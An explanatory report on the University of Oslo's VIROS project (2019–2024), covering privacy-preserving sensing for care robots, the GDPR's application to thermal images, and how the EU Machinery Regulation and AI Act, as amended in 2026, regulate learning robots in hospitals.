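# Vulnerability in the Robot Society (VIROS): the University of Oslo's project on the law, ethics and engineering of robots

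## What was VIROS, and what did it set out to test?

Vulnerability in the Robot Society (VIROS) was a University of Oslo research project on the law, ethics and engineering of robots that use artificial intelligence. It ran from 2019 into 2024, and the Research Council of Norway funded it. The law faculty's Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law (NRCCL) ran the project with the Robotics and Intelligent Systems group (ROBIN) at the Department of Informatics. The two groups aimed to develop technology and proposals for regulation side by side, with a focus on privacy, security and safety in health care, according to the University of Oslo's *Vulnerability in the Robot Society (VIROS)* (2024). The word "vulnerability" fits both the patients and older people who meet the robots and the robots' software, which an attacker may be able to break into.

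### Why robots among people raise new questions

Robots have mostly worked in factories, where the simplest way to protect people from a dangerous machine is to keep them away from it. That isn't possible in a hospital corridor. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, uses the example of a service robot that finds its own way around a hospital and does various jobs among patients and staff. Its designers have to plan for patients who step into its path or find a tall machine frightening. Such robots have spread more slowly than the European Parliament expected in 2017, as Mahler also notes, so part of the legal debate is about machines that few patients have encountered.

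Lawyers often call a machine like this a smart robot, though no EU statute uses the term. In its 2017 resolution asking for EU rules on robotics, the European Parliament listed the characteristics of a smart robot: it acts with some autonomy, adapts its behaviour to its surroundings, has at least a minimal physical body and is not a living thing. The Parliament treated learning from experience as optional. A care robot helps patients, older people or people with disabilities, or the staff who look after them, and it may be smart or quite simple. Human-robot interaction means both the contact between people and robots in a shared space and the research field that studies it.

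Engineers often divide a robot into sensors, software that decides what to do, and motors that move the body. The University of Oslo's *Robotics and Intelligent Systems group* (2024), a slide overview of ROBIN's research, relates the project's three concerns, privacy, security and safety, to these parts. Privacy problems begin with the sensors, because the camera that lets a robot avoid a patient also films the patient. Security problems arise when an intruder steals the sensor data or takes over the controls, much as malware takes over a computer. Safety problems come from movement. A robot that works close to people can hit someone by accident or because an intruder is steering it, so a security failure can cause a safety failure.

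Saplacan's *The importance of standarization within new technological areas* describes Romibo, a small robot that therapists used with autistic children. Its maker sold it in Europe as a toy and followed the rules for toys, but not all the health and data standards that therapy would require. One informant said that the United States treated the same robot as a medical device. Another, discussing consent at home, said that a care service should send a person to ask whether someone wants a robot, because a robot sent to ask would already be in the house.

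Robots also affect people who never asked for them. Naomi Lintvedt, a doctoral researcher on the project, told an online seminar in November 2021 that a care robot's sensors also pick up the nurse, the visiting relative and anyone else in the room. A robot may also end up in a setting its designers never had in mind. Chuang reported from the seminar that Lintvedt said hospitals had used an industrial type of robot for triage during the pandemic.

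### The laws in play

Four EU laws matter for most of what follows. Norway is not an EU member but implements much of the EU's technology regulation.

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, and it applies in Norway. It binds whoever chooses to use the robot, such as a hospital, and not the manufacturer, a gap that the University of Oslo's page on Lintvedt's doctoral project treats as a central problem.
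- The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, sets safety requirements for machines, including most robots. It replaces a directive from 2006, and most of its rules apply from 20 January 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Machinery Regulation* (2024).
- The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. A July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products. For machinery, KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, those requirements will sit in the Machinery Regulation alone.
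- The Medical Device Regulation covers the safety and performance of products with a medical purpose.

One hospital robot can fall under all four. Before selling it, the manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets its legal requirements. The manufacturer can do this alone for many products, but some riskier ones need an outside body. The Machinery Regulation sets out what a machine must achieve and leaves most of the technical detail to standards. Lawyers usually class technical standards, along with guidelines and codes of conduct, as soft law, meaning rules without direct legal force. But if a manufacturer follows the standards that the EU has recognised for this purpose, the machine is presumed to comply.

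### Dates, money and people

Published figures for the project's funding differ slightly. LawTransform's *New project*, an announcement from a research centre in Bergen, put the Research Council's grant at 24 million kroner. Cristin's *Vulnerability in Robot Society (VIROS)*, the entry in Norway's national research register, lists a total budget of 25.1 million. Both can be right, since the total may include money on top of the grant, for instance from the university, but neither source gives a breakdown that would confirm this. The register lists the University of Oslo as the project's owner and 288285 as the grant number. The funding note in Mahler's 2024 article gives 247947, which is probably a mistake, because ROBIN's slides give the same number as the register.

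The project seems to have continued into 2024. The register lists it as running from 1 October 2019 to 31 December 2023, but that entry dates from February 2021, when the end date was only planned. Lintvedt said in November 2021 that work would continue into 2024, ROBIN's slides of April 2024 date the project 2019–2024, and the lawyers held a conference under its name that year. Late hiring may be part of the reason. Tørresen (2020), in *Robotics Researcher Position*, was still advertising a three-year post in July 2020, which would have run until at least the second half of 2023.

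Lee Bygrave, a law professor, led the project. Tobias Mahler, also a law professor and deputy director of the NRCCL, assisted him, and Jim Tørresen, the head of ROBIN, was responsible for the engineering. The register lists twelve participants. Among them were Rebecca Schmidt, a postdoctoral fellow who had moved to Oslo Metropolitan University by September 2023, and Diana Saplacan (later Lindblom), a ROBIN researcher who studied how people experience robots. Adel Baselizadeh, a doctoral student at ROBIN, worked on robot control and on predicting people's movements. Lintvedt wrote her doctoral thesis on privacy in human-robot interaction. Malcolm Langford, an Oslo professor and co-director of LawTransform, was on the team that won the grant.

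Outside Oslo, the team planned to involve two Norwegian robotics companies and one Japanese one, as well as public bodies, consumer advocates and a committee of scientific experts. The University of Oslo's project page does not name the companies. One publicly named adviser, Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, a specialist in robot law at Leiden University, spent a month in Oslo with the project in September 2019, according to Lutz's *Dr. Eduard Fosch Villaronga Presenting at the Nordic Centre*.

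The Japanese company's involvement led Lintvedt to plan a comparison of how Japan and Europe discuss the ethics and law of robots in health care. Studies in anthropology and sociology had found that people in the two regions differ in how they understand robot autonomy and what they consider proper behaviour between people and robots. If a manufacturer builds such norms into a robot, a Norwegian hospital that buys it may adopt them without noticing.

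### Four questions and three hypotheses

The project page sets out four research questions, which come to this in plainer words:

1. How can choices in technology and regulation deal with the threats that robots pose to people's security, privacy and safety?
2. How does a robot's physical design affect those threats, and does having a body justify treating robotics as a separate field of regulation?
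3. As robots develop, how far do the existing legal and ethical frameworks remain adequate?
4. Which technical choices and regulatory models should change, or still need inventing, so that robotics develops in directions the public can accept?

The second question is the most specific to robots. Much of the debate on AI regulation is about software, and a program that recognises faces raises many of the same issues on a laptop as on a robot. If having a body changes little, lawyers can apply the rules on data, AI and products to a robot's parts; otherwise, robots may need their own rules.

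The team divided the work into two strands, one on the privacy, security and safety of smart robots in general and the other on robots in health care. The strands overlap a good deal. For example, the hospital robot Mahler describes belongs to both.

The page also lists "at least three" hypotheses. One is that the move of robots from factories into homes and similar places requires rethinking how designers and regulators handle security, privacy and safety. The team wanted to assess technical, social, ethical and legal factors together. The hypothesis is hard to refute, because nearly any gap in the law will count as support. A sceptic could accept that the gaps exist and still hold that ordinary amendments to existing laws would close them. By early 2021 the team had reported such a gap in how the Medical Device Regulation deals with risks to mental health, and proposed revising the regulation.

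Another hypothesis was that soft law is particularly suited to smart robotics, because the field is complex and changes quickly, though legislation may have to supply some basic requirements and incentives. Experts can revise a standard without waiting for a parliament, but a company can ignore a code of conduct, which is why the team left room for legislation. The EU adopted both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act between the project's start in 2019 and its end, so the lawyers who had set out to ask how much binding law the field needed also had a lot of new law to study. In 2024 Bygrave gave a talk titled "EU Regulation of Smart Robotics: Too Much, Too Soon?"

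The remaining hypothesis, which belonged mainly to the engineers, was that careful selection of a robot's hardware and software will substantially reduce the threats to security, safety and privacy. It is the hypothesis best suited to experiment, since an engineer can replace a camera with another sensor and measure what the robot can still do. However, the page gives no threshold for "substantially", and a laboratory result does not establish how a robot will behave in a nursing home. Tørresen's 2020 job advertisement listed three possible lines of work based on the idea: sensing that protects privacy, machine ethics as a means to security, and patterns of movement that make a robot safer.

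### How the lawyers and engineers worked together

Lintvedt told the 2021 seminar that VIROS was her team's first project on robots, and that it would let the Oslo lawyers work close to the design of a robot instead of doing only theoretical work. ROBIN had bought a robot as a research platform. It had few advanced functions, but the researchers could program its software. Lintvedt's thesis also had supervisors from both law and robotics, with Bygrave as main supervisor and Tørresen as co-supervisor, according to the University of Oslo's notice of its midway assessment.

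Events brought in people from elsewhere. The first was the Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law's *Cybersecurity, AI and Robotics* (2019), a symposium that the centre held jointly with an older project on internet security, about three weeks before VIROS officially started. The next event on record was the centre's *Vulnerability in the Robot Society* (2022), held that September. Its programme included robot demonstrations and a talk by Tørresen on the technology, followed by one from Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar from Coimbra, on robot design and the GDPR. A year later, at the centre's *AI and Health Robotics* (2023), Saplacan responded to a talk on vulnerability by Rachele Carli of the University of Bologna. Tørresen chaired a session in which Arnoldo Frigessi argued for regulating reward functions, the measures of success that some learning systems try to maximise.

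By 2024, the lawyers' attention had spread to AI in general. The programme for that year's conference covered copyright, civil liability, constitutional questions and the AI Act, and no talk had "robot" in its title (University of Oslo, 2024).

*Machine Excellence Tradeoffs to Ethical and Legal Perspectives* (2023), which the University of Oslo lists among the project's publications, is an example of joint research. It is a four-page conference paper by Tørresen, Saplacan, Baselizadeh and Mahler, three members of ROBIN and a lawyer. ROBIN summarises the trade-offs in its slides. More sensors make a robot more accurate and safer, but they also record more about the people nearby. Using more data to develop a system can reduce the data it needs in use, so protecting the eventual patient may depend on first collecting more data from someone else. A robot that knows its user well will act better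 and more safely, much as people adapt to their friends, so a patient who does not consent to sharing data may get a worse robot.

These trade-offs complicate the engineers' hypothesis, since a hardware change that reduces one threat may increase another. Lintvedt found the same difficulty in the law. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation requires a hospital to collect no more personal data than it needs, but in 2021 she worried that a robot with too little data would no longer interpret its surroundings well enough to be safe.

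## Can a care robot track people without invading their privacy?

A robot in a patient's home needs data about people to avoid hitting them. The care service can nearly always name those people, so the GDPR applies. ROBIN's engineers looked for sensors that would record less about people but still let a robot avoid them. Lintvedt argued that one of these sensors, the thermal camera, can reveal things that an ordinary camera can't.

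### Tracking without a colour camera

Robots often track people with a colour camera, called an RGB camera because it records red, green and blue light. In *Privacy-Preserving User Pose Prediction for Safe and Efficient Human-Robot Interaction*, Baselizadeh, Khaksar and colleagues (2023) used a thermal camera and a depth camera instead. The thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so a person stands out against a cooler room even in the dark. The depth camera measures the distance to each point in view, which gives the shape and position of a body but not skin colour or the print on a shirt.

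Software uses the output of the two cameras to work out the user's current pose, meaning the position of the body and limbs. A deep-learning model then estimates the poses that will follow. It is a sequence-to-sequence (Seq2Seq) model, a type that engineers first used to translate text. One part of the network condenses a sequence of poses, and another part produces a new sequence from the result. This estimate lets a robot slow down or change course early instead of braking when the person is already in its way.

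Models like this can need more computing power than a robot has, and one solution is to send the data to a larger computer elsewhere. Baselizadeh and colleagues instead modified the model to need 34% less computation, so that it could run on the robot itself. This helps protect the patient's privacy because images of them don't have to be sent over a network or stored on a server.

In the team's experiments, the system tracked users' movements adequately, and using it with the prediction model improved safety by up to 24% and efficiency by up to 17%. The safety figure is an experimental measure, so injuries might not fall by as much. Still, the tests suggest that a robot can track people without a colour camera.

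The project's robot was a TIAGo, a one-armed machine between 1.1 and 1.45 metres tall. *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare* (Khaksar, Saplacan and colleagues, 2023) lists its sensors as an RGB (colour) camera, an infrared camera, a microphone and lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The paper also mentions a thermal camera and a depth camera. Thermal tracking does little for a patient's privacy if the colour camera on the same robot is recording for some other purpose.

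Software can also reduce what a colour camera reveals. The University of Oslo's publication list for VIROS includes a 2023 master's thesis by Burhan Mohammad Sarfraz on a service robot that obscures people's faces. The robot relies on a face recognition system, so it must detect faces before it can obscure them. *PrivacyLens* (2024) describes a device, developed elsewhere, that uses thermal imaging to help locate people in colour images. It removes their face, skin colour, hair colour, gender and body shape before any data leave the device.

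### What a heat image reveals

In the 2022 conference abstract *Thermal Imaging in Robotics as a Privacy Enhancing or Privacy Invasive Measure?*, Lintvedt pointed out that robotics researchers use thermal cameras for two purposes that are hard to reconcile. Some choose them to hide who a person is. One proposal would use thermal imaging to detect falls in the bathroom, so that nobody has to go in with an older person.

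Others use thermal cameras to learn things about people that the eye can't see. Lintvedt's examples include a robot that monitors older people's physiology through small changes in facial temperature, and another that detects children's emotions. Researchers have also tried to detect fever, pain, sexual arousal, gender and lies from thermal images. Some of these uses are doubtful, especially lie detection, but a wrong guess about a patient's state of mind can be as intrusive as a correct one. Lintvedt adds that thermal cameras can detect people through barriers, although how well this works depends on the material.

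People also leave warm marks behind in a room. *What Happened 3 Seconds Ago?* (2023) describes a model that uses these marks to infer where someone was, and in what pose, a few seconds earlier. The researchers found this easier with thermal images than with colour ones. A thermal camera can therefore reveal something that happened before it started recording.

How much of this applies to a given robot depends a good deal on the resolution of its sensors. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks with Multiple Thermal Sensors for Unobtrusive Pose Recognition* (2020) takes the position that Lintvedt criticises. It argues that low-resolution greyscale heat images show no discernible characteristics of the person, so even a hacker couldn't identify anyone from them. This is a good reply to the worry about emotions, since such images contain no facial detail to analyse, but it is weaker on identification,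 because a hacker who knows whose flat the sensor is in could work out who the person is without seeing a face.

Lintvedt traces the mistake to the narrow idea that people have privacy as long as nobody sees them clearly. Legal scholars distinguish many other kinds of privacy, and the typology she cites includes bodily, spatial and behavioural privacy, as well as decisional privacy, which concerns people's freedom to make their own choices. A robot that follows a patient into the bedroom intrudes on the patient's spatial privacy, whatever kind of camera it carries.

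The assumption also appeared within the project. Lintvedt cites a 2021 article by Tørresen, her co-supervisor, as one of the works taking the view that heat images aren't personal data. In 2023 she published a full article on the subject in the journal *Digital Society*, with "misconceptions of privacy" in the subtitle.

### When the GDPR applies to a robot's sensors

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The data don't have to identify the person on their own. A temperature gun, for example, doesn't store anyone's identity, but whoever holds it knows whose forehead it is pointing at. A legal opinion on the thermal screening that many British public places introduced during the Covid-19 pandemic therefore concluded that a temperature reading will normally be personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Big Brother Watch report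 suggests thermal screening tools in pandemic*. Much the same applies to a care robot's heat images, since the care service knows where it sent the robot and who lives there.

The GDPR gives health data stronger protection as one of its special categories. An organisation that uses them must have a legal basis under Article 6 and also meet a condition in Article 9, such as the patient's explicit consent. The same opinion placed temperature readings in this group, as Big Brother Watch's *Biosurveillance, thermal cameras and your data rights* explains. It also held that screening must be necessary and proportionate, with no less intrusive method available. The opinion has no authority in Norway, and Big Brother Watch published it as part of a campaign against thermal surveillance. But British law kept the GDPR's definitions after Brexit, so the reasoning applies fairly well in Norway too.

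If a robot uses a heat image only to keep its distance from a patient, the image is probably personal data but not health data. Once software reads a temperature from the image or flags a fever, the result is health data. Lawyers could disagree about cases in between, such as a month of stored poses from which a physiotherapist could tell that a patient's walk was getting worse.

Lintvedt would prefer developers everywhere to be cautious and apply the broadest definition of personal data. She argues that most if not all of the data in human-robot interaction can relate to an identifiable person, including technical data on how the robot performs. The drawback is that a hospital would then need a reason to keep the log of a robot's motors and a date for deleting it. But an engineer may need the same log to find out why the robot hit someone, and safety law may require the manufacturer to record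 it.

She asks designers to take a "holistic" approach to privacy, considering what the robot is for and what all its hardware and software can do together, rather than assessing each sensor in isolation. A robot that gives out medicine has to identify the right patient, which may require a colour camera, but one that only has to avoid people doesn't need to know who they are.

Designers should also avoid giving people a false sense of comfort. A robot that closes its "eyes" or turns its back may reassure a patient while a thermal camera elsewhere on its body keeps recording. Lintvedt similarly objects to saying that robots "see", because the word hides how many kinds of data they collect. She cites a proposal that robots should display their sensors, but does not say how a designer would do this. The abstract also gives no procedure for the holistic assessment, so two teams could carry it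 out in good faith and choose different sensors.

### One robot in one patient's home

Lintvedt doesn't discuss local processing, the other half of ROBIN's solution, in her abstract. Local processing partly addresses her concerns because it limits who can get hold of the data, but it doesn't limit what software can infer from the data or change what it is like to live with the robot.

Suppose a municipality lends a robot to an 84-year-old woman who lives alone and has fallen twice. The robot has a thermal camera and a depth camera, and a model running on board works out her pose several times a second. The robot uses her pose to keep out of her way and deletes the images at once.

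For this task, local processing protects much of her privacy, because no employee of the municipality or the manufacturer looks at images of her, and an intruder on her home network won't find any. The municipality still has to comply with the GDPR, which covers the collection and use of personal data however briefly a machine holds them. It needs a legal basis and has to tell her what the robot records, but it can argue convincingly that it collects no more than it needs. The weak point is that the municipality must either take the manufacturer's word that the software deletes the images or pay someone to check, since the manufacturer wrote the software and the GDPR doesn't bind manufacturers.

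One night the woman falls in the bathroom. The robot has to alert someone, and its message that she is lying on the floor is health data that leaves her home. Local processing still helps, because the robot can send a line of text instead of a video. But the nurse on duty may want a picture before deciding whether to call an ambulance, so the municipality has to decide in advance whether nurses may see one.

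Later, the manufacturer adds fever detection in a software update. The robot gets no new sensor and still sends no images, yet the municipality is now processing the woman's health data all day. Lintvedt's argument is strongest here, since analysing the data on board doesn't reduce how much the software can detect about her. The manufacturer might also add medicine delivery. The robot must then distinguish the woman from her visiting sister, and if a heat image isn't enough for that, the municipality needs a colour camera after all, at least during the handover.

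The woman still has a machine in her flat that follows her movements. If she stops walking around undressed or puts off going to the toilet at night because the robot follows her, she has lost some privacy, even though nobody receives an image.

### How people judge a robot's privacy

Older people in Oslo had raised that last concern before VIROS began. In the Multimodal Elderly Care System project (MECS), which ran from 2016 to 2021, University of Oslo researchers explored the idea of a robot that would raise the alarm when something was wrong at home. Khaksar and colleagues report that the older participants were reluctant to use large robots or robots that would watch them. They preferred robots that helped them to robots that monitored their health.

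The project also held two workshops with health professionals, described in *Health Professionals’ Views on the Use of Social Robots with Vulnerable Users* (Saplacan, Schulz and colleagues, 2023). The workshops used the story dialogue method, in which participants bring stories and discuss them together. The researchers invited 33 people and recruited twelve, of whom eight took part. The participants discussed four stories about TIAGo, the small therapy robot Romibo and robot companions, set in homes and health services. The study was mainly about universal design, making products usable by as many people as possible, but the participants also raised the use of data, ethics, responsibility and infrastructure. Eight volunteers can show which problems come to mind in care work, but not how common those problems are or how the profession as a whole would rank them.

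A larger study, Lindblom, Van Otterdijk and Torresen's *A Qualitative Observational Video-Based Study on Perceived Privacy in Social Robots'* (2024), examined how a robot's appearance affects people's sense of privacy. In a laboratory, 50 people with little or no experience of robots watched videos of three robots: PLEO, which looks like an animal; Pepper, which looks like a child; and TIAGo, which looks mechanical and lopsided. Participants thought PLEO protected their privacy best, followed by Pepper and then TIAGo, which they found hard to interpret.

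These judgements are based on looks, which are a poor guide to what each robot records. TIAGo, which came out worst, is the model on which the VIROS engineers planned to use thermal and depth cameras to protect privacy. Lindblom and colleagues were more worried about misplaced trust. A cute robot such as PLEO may lead people to trust it and share data more willingly, so they discuss cuteness as a possible "dark pattern", a design that steers people into choices against their own interests. The participants only watched videos, though. Someone who lives with a robot for months may learn to distrust a cute one, or stop thinking about the cameras.

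Research from outside Oslo also suggests that people judge privacy by what they notice. *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* (2025) cites research in which older adults and professional caregivers linked privacy problems to visual technologies that made them feel observed, but didn't raise privacy when discussing robots. The concern does appear when researchers ask about robots directly. In an online survey of 90 people by Feger, Mayer and colleagues (2024), respondents worried more about privacy when a household robot was more able to move around and handle things. The same team then held focus groups with 22 people and collected 86 ways for a robot to show whether its microphone, camera or internet connection is on. These ideas are a step towards the open display of sensors that Lintvedt left to designers.

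A patient's sense of safety can also differ from a robot's measured safety. Even if the robot predicts her movements well and never touches her, its size or speed may frighten her. The project's publication list includes a 2024 thesis on how a robot's height and speed affect perceived safety, and a 2023 thesis on the material of its gripper. The gripper study led to a 2025 conference paper, "The Wooden Gripper Was Warmer and Made the Robot Less Threatening" (listed on Jim Tørresen's page in dblp, a computer science bibliography).

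### Later sensors and the engineers' hypothesis

The review by Khaksar and colleagues shows how unusual ROBIN's interest in sensors was. It covers 20 research projects on robots in elderly care between 2008 and 2021, and a journal version appeared in 2025. All 20 projects used robots with some kind of camera, and eleven listed facial recognition as a function. Eight aimed to monitor people's health and behaviour over the long term, while only three focused explicitly on the user's autonomy.

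Nine projects gave ethics extensive attention, though in some this was mostly about how to store data. Eight dealt with physical safety, but none of those also considered psychological and social safety. Only VIROS focused specifically on legal issues. Three of the four reviewers worked on VIROS, so they were partly assessing their own work, but the simpler counts are easy to check against the projects' descriptions.

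The 2023 tracking system was an early step in ROBIN's work. In 2024 the group presented PriMA-Care, a dataset for recognising what people are doing around a care robot. It also compared vision-based sensors that year, weighing their usefulness against privacy. Baselizadeh's doctoral thesis, *Advancing Safety and Privacy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), covers robot control and combining several kinds of sensor.

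In *Privacy-Preserving 3D Lidar-Based Multi-Modal Activity Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, Baselizadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2025) moved from predicting poses to recognising activities. They recorded people with ten sensors, nine of which they class as privacy-preserving, and kept an RGB camera for reference. The nine included 3D lidar, wearable sensors, and sensors that measure forces on the robot. The model had to distinguish nine activities, such as touching the robot or giving it an order.

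The team compared two ways of combining the sensor data. One joins the measurements before they enter the model. The other first extracts useful features from each sensor's data and then joins those, and it recognised the activity correctly 80.73% of the time. Random guessing among nine equally common activities would be right about 11% of the time, so the sensors clearly provide a lot of information. But the method is still wrong about one time in five, which is too often for a robot to rely on it alone when deciding whether it is safe to move its arm.

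The result also raises questions that Lintvedt's holistic approach could address. Nine sensors that each record little may together reveal a great deal, and a patient may find a wearable sensor more of a nuisance than a camera on the wall. Tørresen and three colleagues published work in 2025 on forecasting heart rate with ultra-wideband radar, according to dblp. Radar takes no pictures, but a heart rate is health data if the hospital knows which patient it belongs to.

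The evidence for the engineers' hypothesis about hardware and software is uneven. The 2023 experiments support it on safety, at least in the best cases. The argument on security is based on the robot's design, since images that never leave the robot can't leak from a server. On privacy, ROBIN has shown that a robot can do useful work without a colour camera, but the main results of the 2023 and 2025 studies are about computation, safety, efficiency and accuracy rather than privacy.

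Baldassini and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about the whole field of pose estimation in *Don't Call It Privacy-Preserving or Human-Centric Pose Estimation*. They argue that developers judge their systems almost entirely by accuracy, and that nobody should call a system privacy-preserving without measuring privacy. One possible measure is how often someone with the sensor data could pick the patient out of a group. Another is how often they could tell that she was ill, and a thermal camera might well do worse on that measure than the colour camera it replaced.

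## Does EU safety law cover robots that learn and work among people?

EU law covers the physical safety of most robots that learn and work among people, mainly through the Machinery Regulation. Its protection against psychological harm is less certain, and it leaves most decisions about how a hospital uses a robot to other rules. Mahler's 2024 article, based on research that VIROS partly funded, explains how the Regulation applies to smart robots, and that explanation is still correct. But in July 2026 the EU changed how the AI Act applies to machinery, so some of the AI Act duties the article describes will never apply in that form.

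Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. It finds its own way and learns from experience how to get through a crowded corridor without hitting anyone.

### Why the robot counts as machinery

The Machinery Regulation doesn't use the word "robot". It covers machinery, defined roughly as an assembly of linked parts with a specific application and a drive system other than direct human or animal effort. At least one part must move. A delivery robot with motorised wheels clearly fits. The international standard ISO 8373 defines robots more narrowly, since it also requires programming and a degree of autonomy. Mahler therefore concludes that robots will normally count as machinery unless one of the Regulation's exclusions applies. These include weapons, robots in amusement parks, and certain vehicles and household appliances. The exclusion for appliances might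 matter for a simple robot in a patient's home, but not for one in a hospital.

Before selling the robot, its manufacturer must assess the risks over the robot's whole life, including risks from the ways its behaviour is meant to evolve. The manufacturer must then remove the hazards through design or, where that is impossible, minimise them. For a machine that works among people, these hazards include contact. Mahler mentions a robot whose handshake is too strong and one that moves unexpectedly in a public place.

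The assessment also covers psychological stress, such as the fear of a tall machine. However, the provision on stress refers to the "operator", and a patient who passes the robot in a corridor is not its operator. Mahler is more cautious in *Navigating the Machinery Regulation*, a short version of the article that was also produced by VIROS. He finds it unclear whether the manufacturer must assess the psychological effects on third parties such as patients, but considers doing so "practically essential". A manufacturer that tested its robot only on trained staff could probably argue that it had met the duty on stress.

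### Where the robot may go and who supervises it

A mobile robot that runs its own safety functions must either stay within a set zone or be able to detect obstacles, depending on the risk assessment. In Mahler's example, a transport robot could keep to the pharmacy and laboratory wings, where it meets few patients and the staff know how to behave around it. A robot in corridors and waiting rooms needs to detect people. The medicine robot goes to the wards, so it needs to detect people too, and its manufacturer may choose the sensors.

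The robot also needs a supervisory function that lets a person stop it, start it or move it to a safe state remotely. The supervisor must have enough information about the area to do this safely. But the Regulation doesn't specify when someone must supervise or how the hospital should staff the role. On a night shift, the supervisor might be a nurse who is also caring for twenty patients. Mahler expects other rules, standards and the manufacturer's instructions to supply the details, because the Regulation governs putting machines on the market and covers little of their later use.

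Mahler describes much of this as meta-regulation, meaning that the law makes a company manage its own risks and does not prescribe a design. The choice between a zone and obstacle detection is more concrete, and an inspector can check whether the robot has either. Whether it detects people well enough is harder to check without a standard.

### What the robot may learn

A robot that keeps learning may do something its manufacturer never assessed. The Machinery Regulation calls this "self-evolving behaviour", and its main safeguard is that the robot must not go beyond its predefined "task and movement space". If the medicine robot learns that the quickest way to a ward is through a room where patients are exercising, it may take that route only if the room is within this space. People must also be able to interrupt or correct the robot's actions, and it must be able to record data on its safety-related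 decisions.

Setting these limits is difficult for the manufacturer, which may never have seen the building. The hospital decides which wards the robot serves, and it may later install new software or add an arm. Mahler recognises that the limits have to be adaptable and leaves the method to future standards. Without such a standard, a manufacturer could define the movement space as "indoor hospital areas", which would hardly limit the robot.

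The Regulation's ergonomics requirements also cover communication. Where relevant, a self-evolving robot must respond to people "adequately and appropriately" through words, gestures, facial expressions or movement. It must also tell its operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why, but it doesn't owe this explanation to a patient in its path. Mahler suggests that patients and relatives may need communication designed for them, and notes that the provision implicitly treats robots as if they were human. On a robot that delivers medicine, a light showing which way it is about to turn may be more useful than a face.

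### How a learning safety system triggers the AI Act

The Machinery Regulation requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess systems that use machine learning for safety functions and have fully or partly self-evolving behaviour. The medicine robot's emergency stop would need this assessment if it worked this way. It is less clear whether a model that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes counts as self-evolving.

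This outside assessment also matters under the AI Act, because Article 6(1) classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws and the product needs an outside assessment. When Mahler wrote, the Machinery Regulation was one of the laws for which this classification would trigger all the Act's high-risk duties. The manufacturer would have had to show, among other things, that it had managed the risks, used suitable training data and made human oversight possible.

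Other software on the robot is regulated differently. If the hospital installed a program to read its nurses' emotions at work, the AI Act's ban on such programs would apply just as it would on a laptop, regardless of the robot's own safety assessment.

Mahler found that the two laws overlapped in several places. Both require that people can oversee the system and intervene. Both also require records, but of different things and for different periods:

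| | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the system records | Data on safety-related decisions | Logs of events |
| How long someone must keep it | One year | At least six months |
| Main purpose | Showing that the machine complies | Supervising the system |

A manufacturer could meet both minimum periods by keeping everything for a year. But if the logs contain personal data, the GDPR allows the manufacturer to keep them only as long as their purpose requires, and convenience doesn't justify keeping them longer. Under the Machinery Regulation, the data serve only to prove compliance when an authority makes a justified request. A patient knocked over by the robot might need the same data to claim compensation, but would have to use another law to get them.

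### What the EU changed in July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act, which changes the source of the manufacturer's duties. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products in Section B, and the rest of the manufacturer's duties have to come from the law covering that type of product.

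The European Commission must therefore add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data, oversight, logs and quality management, and give a consistent level of protection. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act.

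The dates now depend on which part of the robot is in question:

| What the rules cover | Where the duties are | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| The robot as a machine | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| Other high-risk software, such as some uses of emotion recognition | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI that keeps the machine safe | Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has amended it | By 2 August 2028 |
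| High-risk AI in medical devices | AI Act and Medical Device Regulation | 2 August 2028 for the AI Act's duties |

The first date comes with no transition period, as Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026) warns importers.

Mahler's points about the risk assessment, zones, supervision, learning and communication still hold after the amendment, which also keeps the outside assessment of self-evolving safety systems. The emergency stop still counts as high-risk AI, but the AI Act's main duties no longer apply to it directly. The overlapping rules on oversight and record-keeping should end up in one law. The Commission could then set a single retention period in that law or reproduce the two periods side by side, since the text only requires it to reflect the AI Act's rule on logs.

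The Omnibus also clarified that safety components include any AI system whose failure would endanger people, but not software used solely for convenience or efficiency. The system that detects a patient on crutches is clearly a safety component, while a program that only sorts the robot's deliveries into an efficient order probably isn't.

Trade unions object to the move. Ståhl and Romani (2026) write for the European Trade Union Confederation, in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, that it leaves workers waiting for safeguards whose content nobody yet knows. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and keeps no record of why. If the braking system is self-evolving, the Machinery Regulation already covers part of this case by requiring an outside assessment and data on safety-related decisions. The unions have a stronger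 case on training data, because the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on data quality. A hospital robot that learned to recognise people mainly from images of standing adults might miss someone in a wheelchair.

The AI Act's duties for AI inside products were due to apply in August 2027, but the European Union postponed them by a year for products in general, so the wait until 2028 isn't really a result of moving machinery.

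In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who spoke at the project's 2022 event, criticises the Omnibus from the other side, arguing that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". Whether this is true for machinery depends on what the Commission writes. If it copies the AI Act's requirements closely, manufacturers will consult fewer laws but do much the same work.

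### Medical robots and mental health

The manufacturer might also have the robot visit patients with depression, talk to them and monitor their symptoms. If the manufacturer intends this as monitoring or treatment, the robot becomes a medical device, and the Medical Device Regulation applies as well.

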